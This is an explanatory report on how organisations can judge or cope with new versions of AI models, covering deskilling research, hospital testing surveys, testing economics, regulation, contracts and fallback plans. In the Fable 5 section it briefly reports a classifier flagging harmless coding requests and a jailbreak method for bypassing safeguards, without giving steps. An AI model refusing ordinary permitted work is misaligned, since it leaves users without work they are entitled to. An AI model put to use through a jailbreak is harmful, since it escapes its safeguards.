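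That gap is probably too large. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but those with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only six of the 191 with AI, so more people who struggled with fractions stayed in the AI group. Liu and colleagues corrected this in the second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to six points, with 71% for the AI group and 77% for the others, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, and the others answered 89% correctly.

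Fifteen minutes with AI is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions, but the people who used it had missed some practice, and some may have stopped trying, since they earned the same whether or not they answered correctly. In the second experiment, those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who had worked alone. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test, but people had again chosen how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the gap. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately afterwards, so they can't say whether the effect lasts even a day.

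Easy access to AI may add to the problem. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for help more often when it was easier to get. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, though they may have been weaker solvers to begin with.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. For most of them, signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower improvement. The pattern didn't appear among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI. The study's explanation is that those contests select people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. Two programmers can therefore produce equally good work with AI while one has learned much less, and an employer who looks only at the finished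 work can't tell which of them is able to judge it.

### Doing the work and judging the AI

Most of these studies measured how well people worked without AI, and few measured how well they could judge its output. In the table, "Hümmer and colleagues" refers to *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), a survey of students and staff at a German institute.

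| Study | Participants | What it measured | Did people judge AI output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | Finding adenomas without AI | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors | Finding polyps before, during and after AI use | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Reading code, finding faults and explaining concepts | Not directly, but the quiz tested skills needed for it |
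| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 people recruited online | Solving fractions and reading questions without AI | No |
| Hümmer and colleagues | 21 to 36 people in each of three rounds | Solving problems, and confidence in ChatGPT's answers | Yes, but with no comparison group |

The importance of this gap in the evidence depends on the kind of judging. When the insurer builds a reference set, its assessors decide each claim before they see the model's answer, so they need unaided skill. An assessor reviewing a decision the model has already written also needs the separate skill of noticing errors in a convincing account.

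Tsim and colleagues cite two experiments in which people who relied more on AI detected fewer of its errors but remained just as confident. In another experiment, medical students diagnosed less accurately when given misleading AI explanations than when given none. These results show that people can judge badly while using AI, but not that months of use made them worse judges, since someone who trusts the AI too much may still check it well if a colleague warns her.

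Hümmer and colleagues came closer to following that ability over time. They surveyed people three times over six months, set them mathematical problems, and asked those who used ChatGPT whether its answer was right and whether they could prove it. In the last round, 48% of answers to the hardest problem were correct. Confidence that the answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher, while confidence in being able to prove it was lower. People seem to have believed the answer despite knowing they couldn't fully check it. But the hardest problem would have been difficult to check at any time, and the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that using AI weakened anyone's judgement. The accuracy and confidence figures may also cover slightly different people, since only ChatGPT users answered the confidence questions.

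Research on pilots suggests that judgement may fade faster than routine skill. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which pilots used to automation had largely kept their manual skills but had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues cite other research in which manual flying skills also declined. The insurer's assessors do something closer to diagnosing a failure than to flying manually when they judge a new version, so the 2014 result is more worrying for them.

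No experiment has yet given some professionals an AI model for a year, kept others without it, and then asked both groups to find errors in AI output. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is scarce. Workplace records of AI use cover huge numbers of users but mostly show people applying skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale.

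### Calculators, tutors and reviewers

People have had the same worry about earlier technologies, and were often wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This may be partly because people in cognitive decline stop using technology.

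Calculators are an imperfect comparison, though, because they are almost never wrong. Their users rarely need to catch mistakes, and a replacement calculator won't make different ones. AI users have to notice errors that change with each version of the model. Margondai and colleagues also point out that earlier tools mostly took over storage and calculation, while AI can compose the whole piece of work. They say this might make AI's effects different, but that the evidence is still too weak to settle the matter.

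AI can also teach. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them reduced the harm. Together with the results for programmers who asked about concepts and people who asked for hints, this suggests that learners may keep most of the benefit of practice if they still do the thinking themselves. It is less clear whether they will do so when a deadline is close.

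A more direct reply to Bainbridge is that reviewing AI output is itself practice. A junior assessor who reads 50 of the model's decisions a day sees far more claims than one who decides ten herself. She might learn faster, provided she finds out which decisions were wrong. The Norwegian trial gives this idea little support. Pedersen and colleagues expected doctors to learn from the AI's markings and keep finding more polyps without them, but found no lasting gain. Still, the system only marked spots on a screen, and a model that explains its decisions might teach more.

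Reviewers learn where a particular model goes wrong, as the players in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game did, but that knowledge can lose its value at the next update. The assessors learned to tell a slow leak from a burst pipe by deciding claims, and that skill remains useful whichever model the insurer has.

### Where will the next experts come from?

An organisation that hires fewer beginners will eventually have fewer experts. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the most exposed occupations had seen no such fall.

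Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. Other possible causes are the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that the gap remained when they accounted for changes affecting whole firms and when they excluded technology companies. But the Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the overall mix of American jobs was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT appeared. The two findings are compatible, because a decline among young workers in a few occupations would hardly affect the national totals. Such a decline could still leave those occupations short of experienced people in ten years.

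*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, presents a formal model in which human checking becomes the scarce resource. In the model, the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. The gap between what AI can produce and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and companies have a growing incentive to use unchecked output. Fewer people are also able to check it, because AI does the junior work through which they used to learn. Experts who help to train AI may also be training their own replacements.

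This is a theory, and it depends on verification remaining largely human work. If automated judges become reliable enough to replace most expert checking, the shortage will matter less. So far, though, people have had to compare automated judges with experts to find out which are reliable.

The invented insurer shows why a company might train too few people even if it understands the problem. Suppose a recruit has to decide 1,500 ordinary claims, at ten minutes each, before she can judge them reliably. That takes 250 hours and, at £20 an hour, costs £5,000. Before the insurer had a model, this training cost nothing extra. Now she would be practising on claims the model has already decided, so the insurer would be spending the £5,000 only to train her.

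A rival could then offer her slightly more money and get a trained assessor without paying for the 250 hours. If every insurer waits for another to do the training, they will all compete for the same ageing assessors. Higher pay for experienced people would eventually encourage insurers, or the recruits themselves, to invest in training again. But pay may not rise much until many of those assessors have retired, leaving fewer people to teach recruits.

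## Who checks new versions, and who is obliged to?

In most industries, nobody requires an organisation to test a new version of an AI model before using it, and little is known about how many do. The best figures come from American hospitals and mainly cover predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of falling or of returning to hospital.

### American hospitals

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025), by Paige Nong and colleagues, analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, 2,425 hospitals responded. Healthcare Dive reports that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning errors that affect some groups of patients more than others.

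The next year's survey suggests that hospitals were checking more of their models. ONC, the US government's office for health technology, found that 71% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. Another 11% had evaluated some or a few. At 15% of hospitals the respondent didn't know, even though the association had asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

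*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the same survey to measure how many hospitals tested their predictive models for accuracy, tested them for bias and monitored them after installation. About 47% of the hospitals with predictive models did all three for most or all of their models, and 33% did none of the three that consistently.

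Independent hospitals check their models much less than hospitals that belong to a group. The table shows the share of each kind that checked all or most of their models.

| Hospitals | Tested accuracy, 2023 | Tested accuracy, 2024 | Monitored after installation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 38% |
| Members of a group | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 53% |
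| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 65% |

Whether a hospital belongs to a group makes more difference than its size. One reason may be that the survey accepted tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a group could test a model once and all its members could answer yes, while an independent hospital has to do its own testing.

These figures probably make hospitals look better than they are, since the hospitals reported on themselves and only about half of those invited replied. More importantly, the survey didn't cover what happens when a supplier changes a model. A hospital that tested its model in 2022 and has since received two updates could truthfully say it had evaluated the model. Monitoring comes closer to checking updates, but a hospital may still notice a bad update only after it has affected patients.

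US hospitals have adopted generative AI quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% used it in 2025, most often to write up conversations between doctors and patients. Counting only AI built into the hospital's patient-record software, use rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Of the hospitals using generative AI, 85% got at least some of it from companies other than their patient-record supplier, and 29% had developed some themselves. The study doesn't report how many hospitals tested the generative AI they used.

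Everson and colleagues found that 40% of hospitals doing all three kinds of check on their predictive models already used generative AI in 2024, compared with 61% of those doing only one kind. Another 40% of the hospitals doing all three planned to start using it within a year. These more careful hospitals may have waited until they could test it properly, but the survey didn't cover their reasons.

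In ONC's survey, 74% of hospitals held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating predictive models. Two-thirds named a special committee and 60% named department heads, while only 41% named IT staff. Many hospitals therefore seem to involve people who know the medical work, though the survey doesn't show who judges whether the models' outputs are correct.

### Waiting for complaints

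Outside medicine, many of the available figures come from companies that sell a remedy. Monte Carlo's *Agents in Production* (2026) reports on a survey of 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Monte Carlo sells software for monitoring AI systems, so it benefits if companies believe their monitoring is poor. Of the 165 engineers and developers surveyed, 52% said they learned of problems from customer complaints and 42% said they found them through manual work. These are percentages of respondents, so they don't show that customers discover half of all problems.

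Of the 95 engineering leaders surveyed, 62% said their AI agents had automatic rollbacks or an off switch, compared with 52% of the engineers and developers. With so few respondents, chance could explain the gap, but if managers do overestimate their safeguards, they will see less reason to pay for a test. The survey also found that 36% couldn't switch off or roll back a failing agent within minutes, so a bad version at those companies would keep running for some time after the first complaint.

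Complaints work best when the people affected can see the fault. Someone whose parcel goes to the wrong address will complain the same day, but a patient whose risk score was too low will probably never learn that a model scored her.

### Why organisations skip the test

Nong's team suggested several reasons why hospitals don't test models locally: cost, a lack of technical skill, underestimating the harm, no financial incentive, and the belief that nobody requires a test (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

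Economists call a product or service a credence good when buyers can't judge its quality in normal use, even afterwards, which makes any harm hard to see. Michael Darby and Edi Karni described these goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). They differ from goods that buyers can judge before paying, such as a coat by its colour, or only by using them, such as a tinned soup by its taste. One of Darby and Karni's examples was the removal of an appendix, because the patient feels the same after the operation whether the appendix was diseased or healthy.

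A decision on an insurance claim can be a credence good. Suppose the model attributes a ceiling stain to a burst pipe and pays the customer £3,000. A manager who doesn't know about water damage can't tell whether that was right, and is unlikely to find out later. An experienced assessor could tell from the photographs in ten minutes. Whether an output is a credence good can therefore depend on the organisation's evaluation capacity.

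Darby and Karni wrote about sellers who both diagnose a problem and sell the repair, such as a mechanic who recommends a new gearbox and then fits it. An AI provider is in a similar position when it tells customers that its new version is better and advises them to switch. The provider may be honest, and its test results may be accurate for the average customer. But a customer who can't judge the output has no easy way to find out whether those results hold for its own work.

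Buyers who can't recognise quality may stop paying for it. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026) describes an experiment by Alexander Erlei and colleagues in which people could delegate tasks to good or poor AI systems. When poor systems were common and people received no information about quality, 92.2% of the delegated tasks went to poor systems. When poor systems were rare and people received partial information about accuracy, 5.5% did. Because the share of poor systems also differed, the figures don't show how much the information helped. Panin runs a company that sells AI hardware and so has an interest in making rented AI look bad.

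The staff time needed for testing is a particular problem for small organisations, because the number of cases a test needs depends mainly on the difference it has to detect, not on the size of the business. Marking 500 claims at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours, whether an insurer receives 1,000 claims a month or 10,000. An insurer that receives only 100 a month would need five months' worth of claims for the same test.

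Organisations could spread the cost of testing by sharing results, as members of a hospital group can. Few publish their results, though Verint did when it replaced the model in its customer-service software. An insurer that published its test would reveal how often its own decisions are wrong, and its rivals would benefit without paying. If ten insurers use the same claims product, each also has a reason to wait for another to test the new version first. If they all wait, they will first see how it performs when it handles real customers' claims.

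Shared results would only partly replace an insurer's own test. Another insurer may use the same model with a different prompt, insure different houses and recheck different claims. Other insurers could still use its results to decide what to check, for example if the new version had become worse at handling claims for slow leaks.

### Is a test worth the money?

A simple calculation can show when a test pays for itself. All the figures here are invented. Suppose an American insurer receives 1,000 claims a month and a new version lets through 30 more errors a month than the old one. Each error costs $2,000, counting the wrong payment and the work of putting it right, and nobody notices for three months. The loss is:

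30 × $2,000 × 3 = $180,000

A test on 500 claims, at ten minutes a claim and $80 an hour, costs about $6,700. If the test is certain to reveal the problem, and the insurer can then avoid the whole loss, testing pays when the chance of such an update exceeds:

$6,700 / $180,000 ≈ 3.7%

The result is similar with the lower British costs used earlier, £400 for each wrong payment and £20 an hour for an assessor. The loss would be £36,000, the test would cost about £1,700 and the break-even chance would be 4.6%.

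Other assumptions change the result more.

| Situation | Avoidable loss | Cost of test | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $180,000 | $6,700 | 3.7% |
| The test has only a 50% chance of revealing the problem | $180,000 | $6,700 | 7.4% |
| Staff would notice after one month anyway | $60,000 | $6,700 | 11% |
| The insurer receives 100 claims a month, with 3 extra errors | $18,000 | $6,700 | 37% |
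| Assessors read only the 45 claims on which the versions differ | $180,000 | $600 | 0.3% |

The small insurer would save money by running the full test only if it expected more than one in three updates to be bad. Reading only the claims on which the two versions differ would make testing worthwhile for many more organisations. But a test on unusual claims alone would be worthless, because it would miss the errors that reach customers.

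Nobody knows the chance of an update this bad. In VentureBeat's small survey, 45% of respondents whose companies had changed models reported a drop in performance or a return to the old model. If one in ten of those cases was as serious as this one, the chance would be 4.5%, slightly above the break-even figure for the larger insurer. This is only a rough estimate, because the survey did not measure the cost of the damage.

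There is also a good case for upgrading without testing first. New models usually score better than the ones they replace, and an organisation that waits goes on making mistakes the new version would have avoided. Suppose the new version either lets through 30 more errors a month or 30 fewer, and testing it first delays the change by a month. If it's a good version, the delay costs $60,000. With q as the chance of a bad version, testing first pays only if:

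$180,000 × q > $6,700 + $60,000 × (1 − q)

That requires q to exceed about 28%. An insurer that expected three in four updates to be good would do better to switch immediately than to wait a month for the results.

The delay could be shorter, since two assessors could mark 500 claims in a little over a week. If that counts as a quarter of a month, the delay would cost $15,000 and the break-even chance of a bad version would fall to 11%. Or the insurer could switch first and run the test during the first week of use. A bad version would then do about $15,000 of damage before the insurer went back to the old one, and a good version would be in use from the start. Testing would be worthwhile if the chance of a bad version exceeded 4%.

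Switching to a new version before testing it makes sense when the old version is still available and the organisation can correct its mistakes. An insurer that underpays a customer by £400 can pay the difference and apologise. A hospital whose model recommends drug doses may not be able to undo the effects of a week of wrong advice, so it has a much stronger reason to test beforehand.

### What the rules require

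In a few industries, rules settle part of this calculation for the organisation. These rules differ on which changes need checking and who has to check them.

| Rules | What triggers a new check | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A significant change to an authorised device | The manufacturer, with the regulator reviewing either a plan in advance or the change itself |
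| EU drug manufacturing | Any change to a computer system used in production or quality control | The drug manufacturer |
| US banks' models | No fixed event, since the bank decides according to the risk | The bank, or an outside party it appoints |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "substantial modification" | Usually the company that sells the system |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, normally expects a manufacturer to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI because a manufacturer may want to retrain its model every few months. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can ask for permission in advance. It has to submit a plan that describes the intended changes,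 explains how they will be developed and tested, and assesses their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

For example, the maker of a program that finds skin cancer might want to retrain it every year on new photographs. Its plan could state that each new version must find at least 95% of the melanomas in a fixed set of images before release. A version that passes can go to hospitals, but the maker would have to apply again if it wanted the program to diagnose a different disease. StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains that plans cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application, and that any such change outside the plan still needs the FDA's review. IntuitionLabs quotes the FDA as saying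 that departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which means the manufacturer can't legally sell it.

These plans resemble the compatibility gates described earlier, since the manufacturer has to set the pass mark before it sees the results. They would be hard to use with a language model that another company updates, because a manufacturer can't describe a change it doesn't know about. A manufacturer that built a device on such a model would have a strong reason to use a fixed snapshot and retest the whole device before moving to another snapshot.

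The plans bind the manufacturer but don't require hospitals to repeat the test on their own patients. They also don't cover many hospital uses of AI, such as billing and scheduling, because US law generally doesn't treat administrative software as a medical device. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI. Its standards include monitoring and validating safety, according to HIT Consultant.

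Drug manufacturers have more direct duties as users. Under Annex 11 of the EU's manufacturing rules, they may change a computer system used in production only "in a controlled manner in accordance with a defined procedure". The rule doesn't mention AI, but IntuitionLabs argues that it covers changing the model. If a factory's software referred to its model by an alias, the provider could change the model before the factory had followed its procedure.

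The most detailed guidance on models for American banks leaves out generative AI. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. It applies to statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It therefore covers a bank's program for estimating the risk that borrowers won't repay, but not a language model that summarises their applications. The regulators explain that generative and agentic AI are new and changing quickly, and they expect banks to work out suitable controls for themselves. According to KPMG, the regulators plan to ask the industry for information about these systems.

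The guidance would otherwise suit the problem well. It accepts that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but still advises a bank to have the vendor's model validated, by its own staff or by outsiders. Validation means checking whether the model works as expected and where it fails. The bank should normally do this before first use, then keep comparing the model's output with actual outcomes. If it urgently needs to use a model before validation, it should pay closer attention to the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

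The regulators also describe "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. OpenAI's testers had at least some of that expertise in April 2025, when they felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off, but their concerns didn't stop the launch.

Under Federal Reserve guidance, how often a bank validates a model depends on the model's purpose, its risks and how often it changes. No date or event automatically requires a new validation. Regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if a bank's poor control of its models makes it unsafe or breaks the law.

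The EU's AI Act (2024) applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, including those that sort job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. The list doesn't include systems that decide home insurance claims. A company that sells a high-risk system must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and human oversight. The company must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For most of the listed uses, the company does the assessment itself.

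The Act calls the seller of the finished system its provider. For the hypothetical insurer, this would be the software vendor, and the company that trained the underlying model would have separate duties. Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have had to give businesses that build on those models up-to-date documentation of what the models can and can't do, but they don't have to show that a new version will do a particular customer's work as well as the old one.

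Under the Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the seller's instructions, monitor the system's performance and report serious problems. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a company that had let its experts go would have to find others. But the Act doesn't generally require the organisation to run its own accuracy test on each new version. If the organisation substantially modifies the system itself, it takes on the seller's duties as well.

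The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety rules.

### What contracts cover

Where no regulator requires a test, an organisation's contract may determine whether it has a chance to run one. According to IntuitionLabs, when a model on Microsoft's Azure cloud service retires, Microsoft automatically moves most customers to a replacement unless they have opted out. It doesn't move customers who pay for reserved capacity, so their software stops working if they haven't chosen a new model in time. A customer that isn't ready on the retirement date therefore gets either an untested model or an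 outage. A clinic that uses the model to sort urgent messages might prefer the untested model, while an insurer might prefer to delay claims for a day.

Contracts and published policies tend to be more precise about dates than about quality. Google Cloud, for example, promises not to move a published retirement date earlier. That gives customers a dependable deadline for their tests, but it doesn't assure them that the replacement will be as good.

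Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial firm's contract for technology that supports a critical or important function must require the supplier to report developments that might materially affect its ability to provide the service at the agreed level. The contract must also give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier. But if the agreed level covers only speed and availability, a model that answers on time but gets 3% more claims wrong may still meet it.

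The insurer could try to add an accuracy requirement to the contract. It might require the vendor's system to decide at least 97% of ordinary claims correctly on an agreed reference set, and allow the insurer to leave if a new version fails. This wouldn't help much unless the insurer had a reference set and people who could mark the answers, because it couldn't enforce the requirement without them.

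Panin advises companies to demand notice before a provider changes a model's reasoning effort or the way it routes requests. A large bank may manage to negotiate this, but an insurer with 1,000 claims a month will probably have to accept standard terms. The insurer's software vendor can't promise more warning than it receives from the model's provider. The vendor could still agree, at little expense, to pass on every notice within a day and to record which model handled each claim.

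### The class action over Claude

Customers have also sued over the quality of an AI service. Panin reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was defending a consolidated consumer class action in California, *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation*. The plaintiffs allege that Anthropic wrongfully degraded its paid Claude Pro and Max subscriptions between 4 March and 6 May 2026, a period that includes the three faults the company later acknowledged in Claude Code. Panin mentions no ruling on Anthropic's liability.

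Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) describes a complaint by Isabelo Pascual about both the quality and the amount of service subscribers received. He says they paid full price while Claude Code reasoned less well, lost context and repeated tasks. He also objects to a change on 26 March that made customers use up their allowances faster at busy times on weekdays.

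A separate case concerns only the advertised amount of use. According to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026), the company asked a judge in September to dismiss the case, arguing that its subscription terms were clear and wouldn't have misled a reasonable customer. A decision might not settle the dispute about quality, because it is easier to define a usage allowance in a contract than to define good reasoning.

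Even a win for the subscribers might not help a business that uses a model through an API, since its rights would depend on its own contract. The subscribers also have evidence that most customers lack, because Anthropic published an account of the three faults. If a provider never acknowledged a change, an insurer that wanted compensation would have to prove the decline itself. It would need saved answers from before and after the change, and someone qualified to say which were right.

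## What can an organisation do when it cannot judge the next version itself?

An organisation that can't judge a new version of its model may be able to rely on other people's checks instead. Pharmacists hand out tablets they couldn't analyse, airline passengers fly on planes whose engines they couldn't inspect, and banks lend money on the strength of accounts that somebody else has audited. It isn't obvious why a model that reads insurance claims should be different.

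An organisation can reasonably rely on a product it cannot judge when independent testers have examined the product for the use in question, the product stays the same after the test, users report failures to somebody who acts on them, and the maker has to pay for the harm it causes. Even then, a change to a familiar product can get past the checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, an update of an old aircraft. The update included a new control function that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. The function contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

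### Do these conditions hold for AI models?

Outsiders do test some AI models before release. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. They wanted to know whether people could misuse the model, for example to attack computer systems. An insurer has a different question, such as whether the model can tell a slow leak from a burst pipe.

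No tester could cover every task that customers give a general-purpose model. Similarly, regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, but doctors may also prescribe it for others, often with less evidence. Most office work done with a language model resembles this "off-label" use. An insurer can get closer to an approved use by buying a claims product that the vendor has tested on claims. The vendor isn't independent, but it may see more claims in a week than the insurer does in a year.

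An AI product also changes after the test, whereas an approved tablet keeps the same ingredients. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 with a very broad filter for biology questions and planned to refine it later. This was probably worth it, because customers could use the model sooner. But a laboratory that tested the model in its first week would have learned little about which questions it would answer a few months later.

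Reports of failures take time to accumulate. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 14 months after the snapshot's date, so a model could be retired before anyone noticed a fault that hard to see. An organisation also cannot rely much on liability, because contracts for AI services seldom promise a level of accuracy.

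The comparison with medicines works best for narrow products that a regulator has reviewed for one purpose, such as a program that looks for skin cancer. An organisation using a general-purpose model has to find for itself some of the assurance that such a review would provide. It can do this in several ways, but none of the research cited here has measured whether they reduce wrong decisions, so the case for each rests largely on reasoning about how it works.

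### Outside evaluators and shared cases

The insurer could pay an independent claims assessor to compare the two versions, but if its staff cannot judge claims, they cannot judge the assessor either.

The insurer can partly solve this by including some claims whose answers are beyond dispute, perhaps because a builder later opened the wall and found the leak. Suppose it hides 20 of these among the 500 test claims and rejects any assessor who gets four or more wrong. An assessor who is right 95% of the time would fail this check less than 2% of the time. One who is right only 70% of the time would pass about 11% of the time. The insurer needs no expertise to count the mistakes, but claims with such clear answers may be easier than the rest.

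Insurers could also build a reference set together. If ten of them each contributed 50 claims, each would spend about eight hours deciding its own 50. Running a new version on all 500 would cost £1,000 at £2 a claim, and reading 45 disputed decisions would cost another £150 in staff time, so each insurer would pay £115 per update. Testing is more common among American hospitals that belong to a group, which suggests that sharing increases it, but the survey didn't measure whether patients benefited.

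A shared set of test claims has to stay private, because a vendor that knew the claims could adjust its product to do well on them. A firm that insures mostly thatched cottages would also learn little from a set of 500 claims on modern flats.

### Waiting for other users' reports

An organisation that has pinned its model can delay an update and see how it works for other customers. This takes none of the assessors' time, but the organisation goes without any improvement while it waits. If the update would mean 30 fewer errors a month, a three-month delay would cost the insurer £36,000.

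Waiting works best for faults that users can see. Programmers were complaining about Claude Code weeks before Anthropic explained what had gone wrong, so anyone thinking of adopting the tool in April 2026 had good reason to hesitate. Insurers would be much slower to notice that a new version valued water damage slightly too low, and one that did notice might not tell its rivals.

An organisation can delay an update only until the old version is retired, and pinning that version doesn't prevent changes to the harness or the servers in the meantime.

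### Running a model on one's own hardware

An organisation can download an open-weight model and run it on computers it controls. The provider then cannot retire the model, redirect requests to another one or change a filter. The organisation can run old and new versions side by side for as long as it likes, instead of fitting its tests into 60 days. Because the model's weaknesses stay the same, what the assessors have learned about them remains useful.

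Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company gives less protection than running a copy of it, because the host can still change or withdraw the model. But an organisation that runs its own copy has to repair the hardware, install security updates and check that the updates don't alter the model's answers. A small insurer might never find a fault like Anthropic's server bugs of 2025, which took Anthropic's own engineers weeks to trace.

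The model also becomes outdated. It may have little information about a new type of home battery, and its estimates of plumbers' charges will soon be too low. The insurer can add current prices to the prompt, but somebody has to keep them accurate. Newer models may also perform better, and the insurer will eventually have to make the decision it postponed about whether to update.

Whether renting a server saves money depends heavily on volume. Suppose a suitable server costs £2,500 a month to rent and run, excluding staff. The insurer in our example pays its provider £2,000 a month for 1,000 claims, so it would lose money by moving. An insurer with 10,000 claims a month would pay £20,000 and could hire an engineer with the savings, if the server could handle that many claims.

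### Keeping a second supplier tested

To keep a second supplier as a real backup, the organisation has to write a prompt for the second model, test the two together on the reference set, and repeat the test whenever that model changes. It could also send the second model 5% of its live work to check the connection still works.

*OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warns that an organisation isn't really free to change providers if its prompts, tools, tests and stored memory work only with one provider's model through one platform. An organisation can guard against this by keeping its reference set and prompts in ordinary files outside any vendor's product, which takes little effort compared with the weeks a change of model can take.

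A second supplier fails as a backup if the same event affects both suppliers. Two American providers answer to the same government, and two software vendors may use the same underlying model. In 2026, customers of two AI companies had to rely on their fallback plans at short notice.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

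Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen the method used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them too.

The effect on customers depended on how they used Fable 5. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), people who started a new session in one of Anthropic's own products got their usual default model or Claude Opus 4.8. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error. Requests from other companies' software also failed, and Anthropic advised those companies to move to another model. A company whose code already named a second model could have carried on, but others had to wait for a programmer to add one.

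The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the model's new safety classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 would handle some of these tasks instead. A software team that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have needed to test it again, because an older model now handled some of the requests sent to Fable 5.

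This was a mild test of fallback plans. Fable 5 was three days old, so few organisations can have built much around it, and most could return to whatever they had used the week before. An organisation that waited a month before adopting any new model wouldn't have been affected. The same order would have done far more damage if customers had used the model for a year and its predecessor had already been retired.

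A second American supplier would have helped with most work, since its existing models were still available. It was less dependable for the newest models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A downloaded open-weight model would have kept running because no provider could switch it off, though a government could still ban its use.

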